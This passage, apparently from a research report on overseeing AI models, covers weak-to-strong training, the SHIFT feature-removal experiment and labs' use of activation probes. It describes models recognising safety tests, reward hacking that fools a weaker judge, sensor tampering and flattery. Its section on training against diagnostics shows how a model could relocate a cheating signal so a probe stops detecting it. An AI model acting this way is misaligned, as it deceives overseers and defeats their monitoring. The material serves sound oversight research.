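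The researchers tried this on 191 questions the model was especially unsure about. Accuracy was higher than that of people working unaided, by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required searching, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard academic questions. It was no higher on three tests of spotting deception, probably because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was being deceptive. The 191 questions came from eight datasets, so each gain is based on a small number of questions.

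Splitting an answer into parts can also locate an error within it. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks mathematical proofs into small steps. Experts inspected 50 of these breakdowns and found that 43 preserved the first error in the original proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes having a model divide a solution in two, divide the halves again, and look for errors in the whole solution and in every piece. Experts can then spend their limited time checking the errors the model proposes.

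Knowing where an error appears in the output makes tracing much more specific. Suppose a 2,000-token research plan rests on a false assumption stated in 30 tokens. The researcher can measure the log-probability of those 30 tokens, given everything before them, instead of the log-probability of the whole plan. This excludes components that affect only the rest of the plan. The first error is the best place to start, since later ones may follow from it.

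But mistakes can accumulate over many small checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If people wrongly reject 5% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, they will reject at least one step in 64% of correct 20-step proofs.

Splitting a question into parts may leave some parts as open-ended as the original. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how important an experiment is, which experts may disagree about even when they agree on every measurement. According to the paper, splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

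Specialists can sometimes help without splitting the task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) asks them to rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist might know that a patient's problem is not the heart without knowing what it is. For diagnosis, this is nearly as good as the correct answer. If the model answered "heart disease", the researcher can look for components that raise that answer's probability p, using

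m = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Lowering m moves the model away from a known mistake, though possibly towards another one.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a capable model on labels from a less capable one and see whether it becomes more accurate than its teacher. They measure success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

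where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters to train a student with four billion to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97. Some of this success was specific to the test. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

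*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding labels from the weak teacher eventually erased the student's advantage. The student had presumably begun to copy the teacher's mistakes as well.

A student model trained on weak labels can label far more answers than a person could, but if it is a copy of the suspect model, it may keep that model's misconceptions and so evaluate that model poorly. Labels from ICM have the same weakness. A model from another family might avoid some of these mistakes, and it doesn't always have to be stronger. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one on general knowledge questions, but less well on open-ended factual questions.

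### Judging a model by how it reaches its answers

All these methods examine what a model writes. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks proposed examining how the model arrives at its answers instead, an approach Marks calls cognition-based oversight. The aim is to check whether the model processes information as its developers intended, even if its answers look fine.

Marks made the problem precise by starting from a pessimistic assumption. Take two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, that give the same answer on every available example:

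C₁(x) = C₂(x) for all x in A.

The set A is part of a larger set of tasks, D, and one of the classifiers is more accurate on D. Their outputs on A are identical, so the researcher must use their activations on A to work out which classifier is more accurate, without any labelled example on which the two disagree.

In the relaxed version of the problem, the researcher also has unlabelled examples from the rest of D, so they can see where the classifiers disagree but not which is right. In the hard version, they don't have these examples. Distinguishing the direct translator from the human simulator in the diamond thought experiment is an instance of this problem, since the two agree on every scene that people can judge.

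#### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and coauthors solved a simple case of the hard version with a technique called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). They wanted a classifier that could tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training examples, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could label every example correctly using gender alone.

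They attached a linear classifier to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it on these biographies. They then tested it on a balanced set that also contained female professors and male nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time.

SHIFT tries to fix this without using the balanced set:

1. Train sparse autoencoders on the model's activations.
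2. Use patching or a gradient-based estimate to rank the features by their effect on the classifier's output for the original biographies. A cut-off, which Marks describes as arbitrary, left 67 features.
3. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and the words it promotes. Of the 67 features, 55 appeared to concern gender.
4. Set those 55 features to zero.
5. Retrain the linear classifier on the original biographies, with the 55 features still at zero.

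The classifier was right about profession 89% of the time after step 4 and 93% of the time after step 5, which was as good as a classifier trained directly on the balanced set.

The method used labels, but none that could separate gender from profession until the final test.

| Stage | Information it needed |
|---|---|
| Training the first classifier | Profession labels, which always matched gender |
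| Ranking the features | The classifier's behaviour on the same biographies |
| Choosing which features to remove | A person's decision that gender was irrelevant |
| Removing them | No labels |
| Retraining the classifier | The original labels again |
| Measuring the result | Profession and gender labels for the balanced set |

Like other label-free measures, the ranking shows what drives the output, whether or not the output is right. The person's decision in the third row gives the repair its direction. That person had to know that being male shouldn't count against being classified as a nurse, without needing to know whether any particular man was one. This can be much easier than judging individual answers, but for a research plan it may not be clear which considerations should matter.

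One reader questioned whether SHIFT had solved the hard version, because the researchers had trained and interpreted their sparse autoencoders using a large collection of ordinary text, which surely included male nurses. Marks expected the original biographies to be enough, because a feature that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise. The researchers could not strictly rule out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses, but suspecting one would be strange. Marks accepted that such doubts could become more serious with larger models and subtler behaviour.

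The experiment also had just one classifier to assess instead of two to compare. Marks thinks this made it harder because there was no good classifier to use as a reference.

#### Telling "true" from "true according to people"

Gender is an easy feature to recognise and dismiss, but Marks expects the same procedure to fail completely on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. One classifier might rely on a feature for "true" and the other on a feature for "true according to smart humans". Both features would be active on the same statements wherever people can check the answer, so reading those statements would leave the features as hard to tell apart as the classifiers' answers.

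One of the two ways forward Marks suggests is to interpret a feature by its connections to other features as well as by the text that activates it. For example, a feature for human opinion might receive input from features that represent who is reading. Another of Marks's readers pointed out that a classifier would look suspicious if it used the asker's intelligence to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it.

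The other is to choose problems where the features are easy to judge even though the answers are not. Marks's best example is measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the sensors show success without achieving it. A classifier that predicts only what the cameras will show has to represent the cameras in every case, while one that tracks the diamond itself has less need to. The researcher can then check whether the classifier's answer depends on features for cameras, which seems far easier than judging whether a feature represents truth.

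This would not catch every failure. A model that sincerely believes something false might use exactly the features that its developers wanted.

#### Whether this is scalable oversight

Marks originally presented this work as a form of scalable oversight. One researcher liked the proposal but objected to the term, arguing that scalable oversight usually means judging what a model did on a particular occasion, not whether it would behave badly on another. If the term covered both, the researcher argued, solving scalable oversight would amount to solving the whole safety problem.

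Marks agreed that the usage was non-standard and edited the text, but kept the title. Marks also defended part of the original claim, arguing that some outputs are already bad but hard to notice, such as those of a model that has learned to flatter its evaluators. Internal evidence, on this view, could help expose them.

Diagnosis can show that a model relies on the wrong features without showing that a particular answer is wrong. The classifier that relied on gender gave the right answer nearly every time on the original biographies. SHIFT showed that it would fail on male nurses, but did not show that any of its answers on those biographies was wrong. A judge who rejected answers because of the features behind them would often reject correct ones.

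### Giving internal evidence to a weaker judge

A direct test of this idea would have a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answers with and without evidence from its activations. One of the methods in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment comes close. An agent trained a CCS probe on the stronger model's activations and combined its output with the weak teacher's labels as follows:

1. Choose the end of the probe's direction that agrees with most of the weak labels. This settles which end means "yes", which CCS cannot do by itself.
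2. If the probe and the weak label agree on an example, give it a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences.
3. If they disagree, reduce its weight sharply, since at least one of them must be wrong.
4. Train the strong model on examples sampled according to these weights.
5. Adjust the model further so that its preferences are confident and stay the same when the two responses swap places.

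This method reached a PGR of 0.93, compared with 0.23 for the best human-tuned method. The result is promising but doesn't show how much the probe contributed, because the method also included the consistency training in step 5 and an average over 16 training runs. The method also wasn't entirely label-free. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which was calculated from the correct answers.

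Other tests of internal evidence do not show what a weaker judge would do with it, because they used investigators that were at least as capable as the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave descriptions of activations to an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose target was a version of the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The CHIVE experiments, where such tools did not help, also used strong predictors.

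How the judge sees the evidence could matter as much as its quality. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant. This suggests people were accepting good suggestions more than catching bad ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a finding by Jain and colleagues that showing people a model's evidence without its verdict avoided over-reliance, while showing them the verdict did not. It may therefore be safer to tell a judge that an answer depended on features for cameras than that a probe rated it false.

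### How laboratories use internal evidence

Developers already use evidence from activations to investigate their own models. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include finding root causes and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Detecting unwritten reasoning has become more important as models do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

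One of Anthropic's investigations shows how internal evidence can lead to a repair. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. In one prompt that mentioned vodka, signs of "Russian" appeared in the activations before that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This evidence led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

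It is hard to tell whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in Opus 4.6 by describing its activations at 50 random tokens in each response and checking whether any description mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, at least one description did so in more than 5% of responses. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

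Nobody can check directly whether the model was aware of being tested, so the researchers tested whether the measurement of this awareness changed as expected. It rose on all six evaluations when they steered the model towards awareness, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts in 11 evaluations more realistic. These results support using the measurement to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model is aware of being tested. On one test, the measurement detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

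OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models at work. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the behaviour, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response. A first layer that takes little compute makes sense when real failures are rare and most alarms are false. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

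OpenAI also finds failures without knowing the correct answer or having access to activations. In Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether the assistant caused it. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in such conversations. In one, a user had felt a strong earthquake, and the assistant repeatedly insisted that there had been none in the area. A researcher could pair a bad response like this with a better one and look for the features behind the bad one. Flattery would be harder to find from users' moods, because it may please them.

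Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a similar shift. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems where it can measure progress.

### Training against a diagnostic signal

Training a model to stop setting off a probe that detects a failure may teach the model to produce the same failure without setting off the probe.

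Suppose a model represents "I can cheat here" as the activation (4, 0), and a later layer uses the first number, h₁, to decide whether to cheat. A probe also reads h₁ and outputs σ(h₁ − 2), which is 0.88 here. Developers penalise the model whenever this output is high. Training could remove the cheating, but it could also move the information to the second number, giving (0, 4), and adjust the later layer to read it there. The model would then cheat exactly as before, but the probe's output would fall to 0.12, so the probe would no longer detect the cheating and its low output would falsely reassure the developers.

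SHIFT avoids this problem because the researchers changed only the final linear classifier after removing the gender features. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so it could not learn a new way to represent gender, as it could if the whole network were trained.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured a similar loss of information in a judge's verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. They used the correct answers only to score the experiment. As training went on, the rewards kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate and, eventually, so did the solutions. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

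They then trained the model to act as a critic too, with a reward for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Accuracy also did not fall after its peak, which matters more because developers can't identify the peak without the correct answers.

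Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit prevented this, but the critic then had to leave out some useful detail.

These experiments concern a judge that reads text, and it is less clear how quickly training would defeat a probe. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's activation descriptions, raises the concern that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would teach them to satisfy the reader and make audits less useful. OpenAI's account of its monitoring also treats avoiding incentives to hide or evade as a separate problem, and Sheahan specifies that users' mood should guide where to look and not be a training target. Monitoring could also get worse without such training. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of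 the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

A safer approach is to use the signal to find the cause and then correct it. In the Russian case, developers could repair the faulty training pairs without rewarding the model for less internal activity related to Russian. They should still check the result with a second detector that played no part in the repair. Repeatedly choosing the version of a model with the best reading would also tend to make the signal less reliable, though less so than training against it directly, because it favours versions in which the detector misses the fault as well as versions that no longer have it.
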